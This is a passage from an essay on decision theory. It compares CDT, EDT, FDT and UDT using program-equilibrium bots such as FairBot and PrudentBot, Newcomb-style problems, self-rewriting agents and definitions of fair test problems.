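X does better by cooperating only against a player who makes the same move as X. Before Danielson, Nigel Howard, who was probably the first to study such conditional strategies systematically, found an equilibrium in which one player imitates and the other follows what amounts to Danielson's rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this equilibrium can guide ordinary players, because nothing determines which of them should imitate, and neither has reason to trust the other's announced intention. Conditional strategies are more convincing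 as designs for agents, which is how Danielson used them.

*Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (Philipps 1994) describes the dispute that followed. Danielson saw a "rationality gap" in Gauthier's theory because he thought reason requires cooperating only with people who would otherwise not cooperate. Philipps compares two merchants. The conditional cooperator always sells at a fair price, while the reciprocal cooperator does so only if the customer bargains. Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a moral monster.

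That reply has force against Danielson, because both philosophers were trying to derive morality from rational self-interest. It has less force against orthonormal's criterion, which is about payoffs, but it affects orthonormal's speculation about deriving moral rules from a better decision theory. If the better theory exploits trusting agents, a rule against exploiting them has to come from elsewhere, such as concern for others or fear of punishment.

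Gauthier's argument also has a gap that FairBot later closed. Two constrained maximizers will each cooperate if they expect the other to, but Mintoff observes that this does not guarantee that either will, since each may wait for the other. Defining a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with constrained maximizers would be circular. Richmond Campbell suggested testing instead whether a player would return cooperation when moving second. CooperateBot passes that test, so a constrained maximizer under Campbell's definition would still cooperate with it. Getting Danielson's answer would require also testing whether the player would return defection, which is close to what PrudentBot checks by using DefectBot.

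Critics also objected that the averages hold the population fixed while one agent chooses its disposition, even though the other agents are supposed to be choosing rationally too. This objection applies to Danielson's figures as much as Gauthier's. According to *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994), Gauthier's argument arguably applies only to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. A programmer who enters a tournament after everyone else has submitted is in the same situation, and the punisher calculation has the same limit.

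In other games, taking the best reply to a constant player can backfire. Danielson also studied Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Mutual defection is the worst result in this game, so suppose it gives each player 10, while a lone cooperator gets 30. X's best reply to a constant cooperator is still to defect, but its best reply to a constant defector is to cooperate. Philipps finds it disturbing that players do well in Chicken by defecting against cooperators and giving in to defectors. The policy also rewards stubborn opponents, since a program that always defects will get 70 against X. This cannot happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defection is also the best reply to a constant defector there.

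### Tolerated cooperators and the defectors who feed on them

Danielson answered the charge of monstrosity with an evolutionary test. As Philipps describes it, a society of conditional cooperators supports unconditional cooperators. Straightforward maximizers exploit the unconditional cooperators, so the society indirectly supports the maximizers too. If the society adopts reciprocal cooperation instead, the unconditional cooperators disappear, and the maximizers disappear with them.

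The arithmetic supports part of this argument. CooperateBots do as well as FairBots when there are no defectors, as in the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, so they can become more common by chance. If running the proof search reduces FairBot's payoff at all, CooperateBots have an advantage. Once they make up a fraction a of the population, a newly arrived DefectBot gets 70a + 30(1 − a) = 30 + 40a. This is more than 50 if a is above 1/2, so defectors can then spread.

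PrudentBots prevent CooperateBots from spreading and leaving the population open to defectors. In a mixture of the two, where a is the share of CooperateBots, a PrudentBot gets 50 + 20a and a CooperateBot gets 10 + 40a, which is always less. CooperateBots therefore decline, and a DefectBot that arrives later finds few of them to exploit. Punishers don't offer the same protection because they cooperate with CooperateBots, as FairBots do. CooperateBots can therefore become a majority among Punishers, and defectors can then invade.

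But the harm from tolerating CooperateBots is limited. Against a DefectBot, a FairBot gets 30 and a CooperateBot gets 10. As DefectBots spread, FairBots therefore become more common relative to CooperateBots and eventually outnumber them. DefectBots then do worse than FairBots and begin to decline. If these are the only three programs, and their shares grow or shrink smoothly with their payoffs, the invasion always ends on its own. A tolerant population may be exploited repeatedly, but it does not reach universal defection.

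The argument also concerns the health of a population, which doesn't matter to an agent in a one-off game unless its payoffs depend on it. PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot for the 20 it gains, and any benefit to later cooperators is a side effect.

Philipps objects to the argument on moral grounds. He compares it with a farmer who kills the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. Applied to people, the same reasoning would justify eliminating the careless to deprive profiteers of an income, or getting rid of asylum-seekers to take away the neo-Nazis' main target. He concludes that the attempt to deduce morality from rationality has failed. His examples work against using the evolutionary test as a moral defense of exploitation, but they do not affect the calculation that reciprocal cooperators earn more.

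### When the partner might be a predictor

All of these arguments for defecting assume that X knows its partner would cooperate regardless. Often X knows only that the partner seems likely to cooperate, which is equally true of a constant cooperator and of a good predictor that expects X to cooperate. Let s be the probability that the partner predicts X's move and copies it, and suppose that otherwise the partner is a CooperateBot. Cooperating is worth 50 to X in either case. Defecting is worth

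70(1 − s) + 30s = 70 − 40s

X should cooperate if s is above 1/2. EDT and FDT agents both reason this way. A CDT agent treats the partner's move as fixed and defects whatever the value of s.

If X could see that the partner had already cooperated, the case would resemble Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. An EDT agent would defect, while an FDT agent would still cooperate if it thought a predictor was likely enough.

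In the tournament, X can read its opponent's code, but some constant programs are hard to recognize. A program might run a long calculation that always ends in cooperation, and no inference module can identify every program of this kind. PrudentBot defects whenever it cannot find both of its proofs. This protects it from exploitation, but it can miss cooperation that FairBot would get.

For example, suppose the opponent is a version of FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA. It defects against DefectBot, but proving this requires the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove. PrudentBot therefore cannot confirm that the opponent's cooperation is conditional, so both programs defect and get 30. The original FairBot does not test for this, so it cooperates with this opponent and gets 50. Barasz and colleagues suggest running the DefectBot test in a much stronger system. PrudentBot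 can then cooperate with more programs and remains just as safe.

People are in a worse position than either program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody thinks human beings are fully transparent, although we can often predict one another well enough to count as translucent. Someone who appears to cooperate with everybody may have formed a view of the other player, so a player who defects because she looks naive is betting that she hasn't formed a view of him.

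orthonormal's "arguably" is therefore reasonable, but it belongs on the circumstances, not on the arithmetic. If X knows that its partner is constant, and nobody else's behavior depends on how X treats such partners, a theory that settles for 50 gives a wrong answer in a one-player game and fails the second criterion. If punishers outnumber constant cooperators, or if the partner is more likely than not to be a predictor, a theory that defects anyway earns less than it could. A good theory would tell these cases apart by calculating what follows from its policy, and would need no separate rule about unconditional cooperators.

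## Simplicity and the exclusion of ad hoc rules

A programmer who knew which games the tournament would include could write a separate rule for each and do well in all of them. orthonormal's fifth criterion excludes such programs because it says a theory should be reasonably simple and free of ad hoc rules.

### CDT with an extra rule

orthonormal's own example of a theory that fails this test is Cliquish Decision Theory. The program X follows CDT with one exception. If the payoff table is that of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and X can prove that its opponent's program is equivalent to its own, X cooperates.

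Cliquish Decision Theory adds to CDT a rule to cooperate with equivalent programs. This makes it more tolerant than CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of its code. A programmer can write the rule precisely, and it doesn't change CDT's answers in one-player and zero-sum games. An agent using the theory cooperates with some agents but never with a defector, because equivalent programs make the same move. It also defects against CooperateBot. The theory therefore meets the first three criteria, and another rule to one-box on Newcomb's problem would satisfy the fourth. orthonormal thought the cooperation rule was well justified but still an ad hoc exception.

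One objection to such patches is that they give no guidance in more complicated problems, such as games with three players. Suppose each player who cooperates pays 20, and each of the other two receives b. X and Y are equivalent programs, and the third player always defects. When X and Y both cooperate, each gains 10 if b is 30 but loses 5 if b is 15. In both versions, defecting is dominant, and all three players would gain if they all cooperated.

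The original rule does not cover a game in which only some of the players are equivalent. A programmer could extend it to "cooperate if any other player is equivalent", which is wrong when b is 15, or to "cooperate if all other players are equivalent", which is wrong when b is 30. A theory that calculates what happens if X and Y produce the same output gets both cases right.

A reader of the tournament series raised a similar problem with two players. Row gets 2 and Column loses 1 if both choose their first option, and otherwise both get 0. The reader asked whether a program in Column's position should accept the loss to help its copy. orthonormal answered that CDT and TDT would refuse, and that a programmer could write a clique's rules either way. UDT would accept the loss in some circumstances, such as when a coin toss assigns the roles, because a policy of accepting is then worth 0.5 ×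 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average. This answer follows from UDT's general principle, whereas a clique needs a new rule to reach it.

Patched agents also miss opportunities to cooperate with agents that work differently. FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other, although they treat CooperateBot differently and so are not equivalent. A Cliquish program defects against both because it is equivalent to neither. They defect in return, and it gets 30 instead of 50. More generally, orthonormal argued that several improvements on CDT can cooperate with one another while disagreeing about third parties, and that Cliquish Decision Theory cannot cooperate with any of them.

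### What counts as simple

orthonormal does not define simplicity. It could mean that a theory has a short description, that all its advice follows from one principle, or that its rules do not mention particular problems.

Brevity alone does not exclude bad decision theories. PrudentBot's two conditions are short, but CliqueBot is shorter, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention an even shorter rule, which is to choose the act that comes first in the alphabet. FDT's formula is also short. It is about as long as CDT's and differs mainly in which variable the do operator changes. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) similarly presents CDT, EDT and FDT as three operations on the same kind of graph. But FDT's formula is short partly because it doesn't specify how to draw the graph, which is the hardest part, and nobody knows how long a full account of logical dependence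 would be.

When Yudkowsky and Soares call FDT simple, they mainly mean that it has one principle, which needs no adjustment for each new problem. The claim has some force, because the same principle recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case. But a theory's principles are not always easy to count. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, trace UDT to two separate ideas: that an agent should choose a policy instead of an act, and that it should imagine a different output of its algorithm instead of a different physical movement.

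FDT's formula does not mention any particular decision problem. Cliquish Decision Theory mentions the Prisoner's Dilemma, though it defines the game exactly. PrudentBot is harder to classify because it plays only the Prisoner's Dilemma and its rule refers to DefectBot by name. If mentioning a particular case makes a rule ad hoc, PrudentBot's test for DefectBot looks ad hoc.

There are two replies to the charge that PrudentBot's reference to DefectBot is ad hoc. First, Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent that provably cooperates with FairBot can exploit CooperateBot only if it consults some third program, so the reference to another program is not arbitrary. Second, DefectBot is the program that always chooses the alternative to cooperating. The tournament version of TDT considers a constant program like this for every option in whatever game it plays, so PrudentBot's test is a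 special case of a more general method. PrudentBot is still a program for one game, and nobody offers it as a complete decision theory.

The second reading seems closest to orthonormal's aim, as long as the principle also gives answers in cases its author did not have in mind. But a theory can combine two principles in one formula and still fail. In 1993, Nozick suggested that people weigh both an act's evidential expected utility and its causal expected utility. This mixture could explain why someone would one-box in Newcomb's problem but still smoke in the lesion case, because the evidential stakes are larger in Newcomb's problem.

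Yudkowsky tests this with a case called Newcomb's Soda. Experimenters randomly assign each participant one of two sodas to drink. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. Everyone who had the chocolate soda will receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. Of the people who choose each flavor, 90% had the matching soda. Choosing chocolate is evidence of having had the chocolate soda but has no effect on which soda the participant had, so CDT recommends vanilla and EDT recommends chocolate.

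With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, the figures are the same as in Newcomb's problem. EDT favors one-boxing, or chocolate, by $799,000, and CDT favors two-boxing, or vanilla, by $1,000. If w is the weight on the evidential figure, the mixture recommends one-boxing when

799,000w > 1,000(1 − w)

which is true when w is above 0.00125. It recommends chocolate at exactly the same weights, so no choice of w gives one-boxing and vanilla together. Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. Three of them one-boxed, and all three settled on vanilla, although one said chocolate at first. Four friends are a tiny sample, but their answers suggest that some people who one-box are not following EDT or Nozick's mixture.

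### A CDT agent that rewrites itself

A new theory may be unnecessary, because a CDT agent could change its own decision rule in advance. Yudkowsky calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent if an agent using it would prefer to use a different one. CDT is reflectively inconsistent for an agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem, because changing its rule before the prediction would cause the predictor to fill the opaque box. The agent would prefer the rule "follow CDT, unless faced with Newcomb's problem, in which case take one box".

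That rule is as ad hoc as Cliquish Decision Theory, but a CDT agent can do better. Soares and Fallenstein work out what it would become with an example in four steps:

1. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself.
2. Someone copies the agent.
3. Each copy has a chance to rewrite itself.
4. The copies play a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other.

With the primer's payoffs, the agent at step 1 expects 50 if it adopts a rule of cooperating with its copy, because the copy will have the same rule. Otherwise it expects 30, so it rewrites itself. If it misses that chance, each copy at step 3 treats the other's decision as independent of its own and expects to lose 20 by rewriting itself to cooperate. Neither copy rewrites itself, and both get 30. The agent's goals are the same at both steps, but its view of what it can affect has changed.

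In general, a CDT agent that can rewrite itself at time t would adopt the rule of doing, from then on, whatever would have been best according to the causal relations as they stood at t. This successor is often called "son of CDT". The rule is short and rests on one principle rather than a list of exceptions. It mentions no particular problem, although it does contain a date.

The date affects what the successor does. Suppose the agent rewrites itself at noon on Monday. Predictor A scanned it that morning, and predictor B scans it in the evening. Each predicts with 99% accuracy what the agent will do on Tuesday, and each offers it Newcomb's boxes. The rewrite can influence B's prediction but not A's. The successor therefore takes only B's opaque box, which is probably full, and both of A's boxes, of which the opaque one is probably empty.

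The relevant time is when the predictor got its information, which can be earlier than the prediction. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem, a researcher has a copy of the original code of a wealthy trading program. She can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the program pays her $100 million. She will release it only if she is confident that the program will pay. Before she decides, the program learns about the scheme and has a chance to rewrite itself so that it always refuses.

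If the program was going to rewrite itself, the researcher could work that out from the original code and would leave the program alone. But a CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can change the copy she already has. If she expects payment, the virus will come anyway, and refusing would cost $50 million more than paying. So the program declines the rewrite, and the researcher, who foresees this, collects her money. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that if the program was certain its simulated copy would decline too, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

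Choosing whole policies does not solve this problem alone. A CDT agent that chose whole policies would refuse ordinary blackmail but still treat the researcher's copy as independent of itself. UDT also needs its second idea, that the copy's output changes with the agent's own.

### Is the cutoff arbitrary?

Critics of CDT find it strange that an agent should treat two equally good predictors differently because of when it happened to get a chance to rewrite itself. Soares and Fallenstein call the rewritten agent unsatisfactory, because anyone with the original code can put it in a situation that began before the rewrite. Yudkowsky and Soares add that advance commitments require foresight and can use up resources. An FDT agent doesn't need them, since it acts as it would have committed itself to act.

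Causal decision theorists reply that the date marks a real difference, because the agent's rewrite helps cause B's prediction but has no effect on A's. Leaving $1,000 behind when A offers the boxes would therefore achieve nothing. Joyce defends ordinary two-boxing in a similar way. He imagines Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it and is rich. Joyce argues that Rachel can admit she would like to be the kind of person who refuses without committing herself to approving of Irene's choice, because she is only wishing for the options Irene had.

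Yudkowsky objects that Rachel's wish is unlike a wish for different genes, because to get Irene's options she only has to be someone who one-boxes, for whatever reason. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Joyce and the philosopher Simon Burgess accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time. Yudkowsky and Soares would call a procedure rational only if the best theory of action endorses it. They point out that a causal decision theorist who loved his daughter might have to hide his textbooks from her, in case she adopted the "correct" theory and did worse.

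The causal reply gives a reason for the cutoff by explaining why the successor treats A and B differently. But that reason appeals only to someone who already thinks an agent should hold fixed whatever it cannot cause, which is the point in dispute. The cutoff also matters less in orthonormal's tournament than it might seem, because opponents read the code that the programmer finally submits. The successor does worse when somebody has a copy or model of the agent from before the change.

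Reflective consistency alone is also not a sufficient test of rationality. In Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box problem, a superintelligence threatens to kill a parent's child unless the parent chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. Any sensible parent who could rewrite herself to do this would do so, but that would not make her earlier way of deciding less rational. Conversely, an agent who always picks the alphabetically first option may be perfectly consistent. It would choose its decision theory the same way, and Yudkowsky jokes that none comes before "alphabetical", so it would never switch. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT is reflectively stable in fair problems "so far as we know".

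### Resolute choice

An agent may be able to bind itself without rewriting its code. McClennen's resolute agent simply carries out its plan. He contrasted it with a sophisticated chooser, which predicts what it will want later and takes precautions, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens.

McClennen illustrates the difference with a game in which Row moves first and Column replies. Row's payoffs are listed first, and the moves have descriptive names here.

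| | Column honors trust | Column abuses trust |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays safe | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better by abusing trust whatever Row does. Row expects this and plays safe, so both get 2, although both would prefer that Row trust Column and Column honor that trust. A sophisticated Column could pay for a device that prevents it from abusing trust and might end up with 2.8, whereas a resolute Column gets 3 without the device.

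Yudkowsky points out that this works only if Row can tell that Column is resolute. If Row is not convinced and plays safe, Column gets 1, its worst result, by keeping its resolution. Column would be wiser to resolve to honor trust only if Row trusts, which is close to FairBot's rule.

Resoluteness does not help with a problem that takes the agent by surprise, so Yudkowsky proposes a general resolution. He imagines Gloria, who always makes the decision that gives the best results to agents who predictably make it. Reena, a resolute CDT agent, could resolve to do whatever Gloria would do in any such problem, and Yudkowsky concludes that she would then turn into Gloria. Soares and Fallenstein's later argument suggests an exception, because Reena has no causal reason to extend her resolution to predictors who already have their information about her. If she used CDT to decide what the resolution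 covers, she would leave those cases out and become son of CDT instead.

Some recent proposals recast theories such as FDT as accounts of commitment instead of rational choice. On this view, it is rational for an agent to resolve now, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed itself to doing. A person who makes and keeps this commitment refuses to pay the blackmailer and takes one box, as an FDT agent does. But she does not have to believe that her choice affects the past, or even that the act is rational when the time comes.

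This reading could make FDT's advice more acceptable to causal decision theorists, who already agree that committing oneself in advance is often worthwhile. Its supporters argue that the gap left by son of CDT hardly matters for human beings, since nobody has modeled them closely enough to predict whether they would make such a commitment. This argument is less convincing for programs, whose old code can survive unchanged.

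The commitment is easy to state, but it is no more complete than FDT's formula. To know what it would have been good to commit to, the agent has to know how predictors and similar agents would have responded, so a theory of commitment has to explain those responses. Causal relations alone do not explain them, because the agent is supposed to keep the commitment even where making it could not have caused any benefit.

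### Simplicity as evidence

Simplicity matters partly because it makes a theory's successes more informative. If a programmer adds a rule that says to one-box on Newcomb's problem, the program's success there shows nothing about how it will handle other predictors. FDT's rule could have recommended one-boxing and then given the wrong answer on the smoking lesion problem, as EDT's formula seems to. FDT gets both right without a separate rule for either, which is some evidence that it will also do well on new problems. The evidence is weaker if someone draws the graph for each problem with the desired answer in mind.

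An ad hoc rule may also feel like a principle to someone who is used to it. Yudkowsky imagines Abby, who chooses sensibly except when she has exactly four options. She then picks the first in alphabetical order, which feels obviously right to her. If she is offered a fifty percent chance of $1,000, a ninety percent chance of $10,000 or an eight percent chance of $100, she takes the ninety percent chance. If someone adds a ten percent chance of $10, she switches to the eight percent chance because "eight" comes first, and her expected winnings fall from $9,000 to $8.

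Abby can discover the fault without first accepting a rival theory. Her four-option rule also conflicts with her own belief that an extra option should never make a wise chooser worse off. A two-boxer has no such exception to give up. CDT has a formula as short as FDT's, rests on one principle, and gives the same kind of answer in Newcomb's problem as in the Smoking Lesion. The fifth criterion therefore counts against repairing CDT with special rules for Newcomb's problem, but it gives a convinced causal decision theorist no reason to think CDT needs repair.

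## Fair tests, and whether one theory can be best on all of them

orthonormal's list requires a new theory to do better than CDT. Any such comparison needs a set of problems to compare the theories on, and the choice matters because someone can always construct a problem that a given theory loses.

### A problem against every theory

The crudest example of an unfair test is an Omega that checks which theory an agent follows. It puts $1,000 in the clear box for everyone and $1,000,000 in the opaque box for everyone except followers of TDT. A TDT agent can get at most $1,000, while a CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. Anyone can rewrite the problem to penalize CDT instead.

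Omega can penalize a theory without examining the player. Let T be any theory precise enough to run as a program. Omega offers ten numbered boxes, and the player may take one. Beforehand, Omega runs T on this problem, works out how likely T is to choose each box, and puts $1,000,000 in the least likely one, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there is a tie. T's ten probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/10, and a follower of T wins at most 10% of the time. An agent with a different theory and enough computing power can also run T, find the money, and win every time.

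This is a diagonal construction. It resembles the proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which uses any proposed program to build an input that the program gets wrong.

Omega can tell the truth without an endless regress of simulations if it tells each agent that either Omega has already run the simulation or the agent is the simulation. If Omega instead told the simulated agent that it had already run a simulation, that would be true only if there had been an earlier simulation, which would require another before it, and so on. Neither agent learns its own choice in advance, so both can finish deliberating.

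Suppose instead that Omega simulates whoever is playing and puts $100 in whichever of two boxes the simulated player does not take. A player who chooses predictably gets nothing, and one who tosses a coin that Omega cannot predict gets $50 on average. Nobody can do better, so this problem gives no reason to prefer one theory to another. The ten-box problem differs because only T's followers do badly on it.

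### What counts as a fair problem

The usual remedy is to judge decision theories only on fair problems, in which payoffs may depend on what an agent does but not on how it decides what to do. Several writers have tried to define fairness precisely, and their definitions count different problems as fair.

*Decision Theories* relies on this simple version when it defends Newcomb's problem as a test. In the later tournament series, orthonormal instead put the condition on the opponent. Each program should be a real attempt to maximize its own payoff, and both payoffs should depend only on the two outputs. For example, an opponent might let X get its best result only if X is provably a CDT program. That opponent is not maximizing its own listed payoffs, so orthonormal does not count the game as fair.

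Yudkowsky's condition applies to the mechanism, the procedure that determines what each agent gets. He calls a problem "decision-determined" if no step of the mechanism uses any fact about the agent except how it decides in the choices it faces at some point in the problem.

A record of past results cannot establish that a problem is decision-determined. In his example, vaccine B causes a month's illness in people with one genotype and a day's illness in people with another. By coincidence, only people with the first genotype have taken B, so everyone who took it was sick for a month, while everyone who took vaccine A was sick for a week. From this record, the choice of vaccine alone appears to determine the outcome. But the outcome also depends on genotype, so the problem is not decision-determined, and someone who knows she has the second genotype should take B.

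Newcomb's problem in its usual form is decision-determined, even if the predictor makes random mistakes. Yudkowsky points out that Nozick's original version is not decision-determined. In a footnote, Nozick specified that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. An agent that one-boxes because of a coin toss would then do worse than one that one-boxes after reflection.

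The wiki entry *fair problem class* lets payoffs depend on an agent's policies as well as its choices. In counterfactual mugging, for example, Omega's payment after heads depends on what the agent would have done after tails. An agent that sees heads never faces that choice, so the wiki's definition includes the problem but Yudkowsky's doesn't. The same is true of blackmail that never happens because the victim would have refused to pay. The wiki's definition also includes the programs described earlier that punish exploiters of CooperateBot, but orthonormal's condition excludes them because they give up part of their own payoff to punish.

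Greene requires test problems to be "theory-extensional", meaning that the conditions for reward and punishment do not essentially refer to the theory the agent uses. He compares a demon that kills CDT's followers to someone who poisons every patient who gets the drug in a drug trial. The patients' deaths would not show that the drug is ineffective.

### A predictor that simulates a TDT agent

All of these definitions exclude an Omega that penalizes agents for following TDT. They may not exclude a variation on Newcomb's problem in which Omega tells every player that it has already simulated a TDT agent facing the same problem. Omega put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took only that box, and nothing if the agent took both. The clear box holds $1,000 as usual.

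A TDT player recognizes that its decision and the simulated agent's decision are outputs of the same computation. It therefore expects $1,000,000 from one-boxing and $1,000 from two-boxing, and it one-boxes. The simulated agent does the same, so the opaque box is full for every player. A CDT player takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. An EDT player can work out what the simulated agent did, so its own choice gives it no further evidence about the box, and it also takes both. If the clear box held almost $1,000,000, the CDT and EDT players would get nearly twice as much as the TDT player.

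The problem seems fair by every definition above, because the boxes have the same contents for everyone and the payoff depends only on which boxes the player takes. Read literally, it also belongs to a narrower class that Yudkowsky calls "action-determined", in which the mechanism uses nothing about the agent except its past acts. He claimed that on such problems no agent can outperform a CDT agent and TDT gives the same answers as CDT. On this problem, however, TDT gives a different answer from CDT and does worse.

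But it does not follow that TDT would do better to recommend two-boxing. Omega could simulate a follower of any theory, with these results:

| What the simulated theory recommends | Its followers get | Other players who take both boxes get |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The simulated theory can avoid losing to other theories only by recommending two-boxing, which costs its own followers $999,000. If Omega simulates a CDT agent, for example, CDT's followers do as well as anyone, but the most anyone can get is $1,000. In a comment on *Decision Theories*, orthonormal wrote that a TDT agent would also take both boxes if it knew that Omega had simulated a CDT agent.

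Whether TDT makes a mistake therefore depends on whether the comparison changes only the player or the simulated agent too. If Omega keeps simulating the same TDT program whatever anyone submits, a programmer entering this one game should submit a two-boxer and collect the extra $1,000. If changing TDT would also change the simulated agent, switching to two-boxing would lose far more than $1,000. A TDT agent that could turn itself into a CDT agent would therefore decline, as long as it expected the simulated agent to make the same choice.

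The ten-box problem is worse for the simulated theory, because nothing T could recommend would give its followers more than a 10% chance of winning. One proposed solution is a variant of TDT that differs trivially from the simulated program and can therefore treat its own decision as separate from the simulation's. But if trivial differences were enough to separate two agents, variants of TDT would also stop cooperating with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, like CliqueBots, which cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. And Omega could simulate the variant instead.

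Another proposal is to give each TDT agent a random bit. Agents with a 0 always take box 1, and agents with a 1 always take box 2. If Omega simulates an agent with a 0, it puts the money in box 2, the lowest-numbered box that this agent never takes, and players with a 1 win. If it simulates an agent with a 1, it puts the money in box 1, and players with a 0 win. A TDT player then wins half the time, and so does any other player who does not know the simulated agent's bit. But this fails if Omega averages over both kinds of agent, because it then puts the money in box 3.

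A stricter definition of fairness could exclude any problem whose mechanism refers to a particular theory. That would rule out the ten-box problem, but also some ordinary games. Suppose two players get a prize only if they choose differently, and one of them is known to follow TDT. The other player's payoff depends on what TDT recommends, though nobody designed the game to make TDT look bad. If a theory became popular, its followers would often meet one another in games like this, and a good theory should recommend something useful to them.

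### Whether fairness favors one-boxers

Causal decision theorists can object that their opponents have defined fairness so as to admit Newcomb's problem. If only action-determined problems counted as fair, Newcomb's problem would not qualify, because the predictor responds to a decision the agent has not yet made. CDT would then not lose on any fair problem. Yudkowsky admits that there is something just about holding agents accountable only for what they have actually done. He also states the objection more generally, saying that deciding is meant to bring about good effects through one's acts, and a predictor adds a further effect of the decision process itself. On this view, the predictor is no better than someone who pays people for believing that the sky is green.

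One reply is that the wider class of problems includes the narrower, action-determined class. A mechanism that responds to an agent's past act can be rewritten as one that responds to what the agent decides, but the reverse is not always possible. Gloria, Yudkowsky's ideal decision-maker, matches CDT on action-determined problems and outperforms it on some others, so accepting the wider class does not penalize CDT for the answers it gets right.

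However, Yudkowsky defines Gloria as an agent who knows how decisions lead to outcomes and picks the decision with the best outcome. No formula guarantees that an actual theory will match her. An agent can also do at least as well as everyone else without doing well. If Omega fills the opaque box by simulating Gloria, whoever is playing, her rule seems to require taking both boxes, because doing so earns any player $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. She would then leave with only $1,000, though no other player would do better.

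The philosopher Derek Parfit described a more natural case. A selfish man is stranded in the desert and cannot lie convincingly. In Yudkowsky's version, an equally selfish driver is willing to spend $20 on food and gas to rescue him in return for $100 at the end of the trip. Paying will do the man no good once he is home, so if he follows CDT he will not pay. The driver sees in his face that he won't pay and leaves him there.

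The driver wants to make $80, not to reward irrationality. People often treat one another according to what they expect each other to do, and even a slight ability to predict is enough to matter. Suppose rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the man. The reward costs him at most $100, so he gains by being someone who keeps his promise if this raises his chance of rescue by a little more than one in ten thousand.

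A causal decision theorist might answer that drivers rely on reputation, which depends on past acts, so CDT can recommend paying in order to be trusted later. But this works only if others judge the man only by his record. Yudkowsky imagines Newcomb's problem repeated five times. In the fifth round, a CDT agent takes both boxes because its choice can't affect any later round. A predictor that understands this will leave the opaque box empty in the fifth round whatever the agent does in the fourth, so the agent has no reason to one-box in the fourth round either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

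Parfit's case supports looking beyond action-determined problems, but it also raises a problem for Yudkowsky's own definition. Some people may blush more than others because of how they reason, and a man who sincerely but wrongly believes that he will pay might get a free ride, so the outcome depends on more than the decision. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the case is not strictly decision-determined and that Gloria's rule does not apply to it. The critics are therefore right that where to draw the boundary is a choice, and that it affects which theory wins. But ruling out every problem that involves prediction would also rule out much of ordinary life.

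### Obstacles to a best program

When programs can read each other's code, no program X does at least as well as every other program against every opponent. For any X, there is a possible opponent that recognizes X's code, defects against X, and cooperates with every other program. With the payoffs used earlier, X gets at most 30 against this opponent, while any other program that defects gets 70.

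That opponent depends on recognizing the text of X. Barasz and colleagues ask whether a program could be best among modal agents, which respond only to what they can prove about their opponents' behavior. They find three obstacles.

Modal agents can still reward or punish each other for almost anything. If two modal agents treat any modal agent differently, some third modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. It can do this by checking how its opponent treats an agent the two treat differently. TrollBot, for example, checks how its opponent treats DefectBot. So any useful definition of "best" has to allow for a program that loses in one game because it made a sensible move in another.

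The second obstacle is that a test using only modal agents can miss weaknesses, such as JustBot's vulnerability to a program that recognizes FairBot's code.

The third is a family of programs called WaitFairBot, which defeat other programs by being hard to predict. Just as PA+1 adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. For a chosen number K, WaitFairBot cooperates with X if both of these conditions hold:

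- PA+K proves that X cooperates with WaitFairBot.
- PA+K is consistent.

Assuming that these systems prove only truths, the second condition always holds, so it makes no difference to what WaitFairBot does. But it does affect what other programs can prove about WaitFairBot. Against FairBot, the result is as follows:

1. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that WaitFairBot cooperates.
2. PA could then also prove the second condition, that PA+K is consistent.
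3. But PA cannot prove even its own consistency, let alone that of PA+K.
4. FairBot therefore finds no proof and defects.
5. PA+K cannot prove that FairBot cooperates, since this is false, so WaitFairBot defects too.

Both programs get 30. CooperateBot gets 50 against the same opponent, because PA+K can easily prove that CooperateBot cooperates. A version of FairBot that searched for proofs in PA+(K+1) would also get 50, but a WaitFairBot with a larger K would defeat that version.

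Barasz and colleagues sketch a proof that any modal agent which defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. orthonormal's third criterion requires a theory to defect against DefectBot, so every modal agent that meets it does worse than CooperateBot against some opponent.

These obstacles resemble earlier results by Luca Anderlini (1990) and David Canning (1992), who showed that optimality is impossible in games where Turing machines (a standard mathematical model of computers) can read each other's code. Barasz and colleagues leave open whether some natural definition of a best program would fit modal agents, or whether a slightly broader class of programs would avoid some of the obstacles. A broader class could include a program that cooperates with another program Y only if it can prove both that Y cooperates with it and that no program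 can exploit Y. Modal agents cannot do this because they can consult only a fixed set of other programs.

### When an agent can work out the prediction

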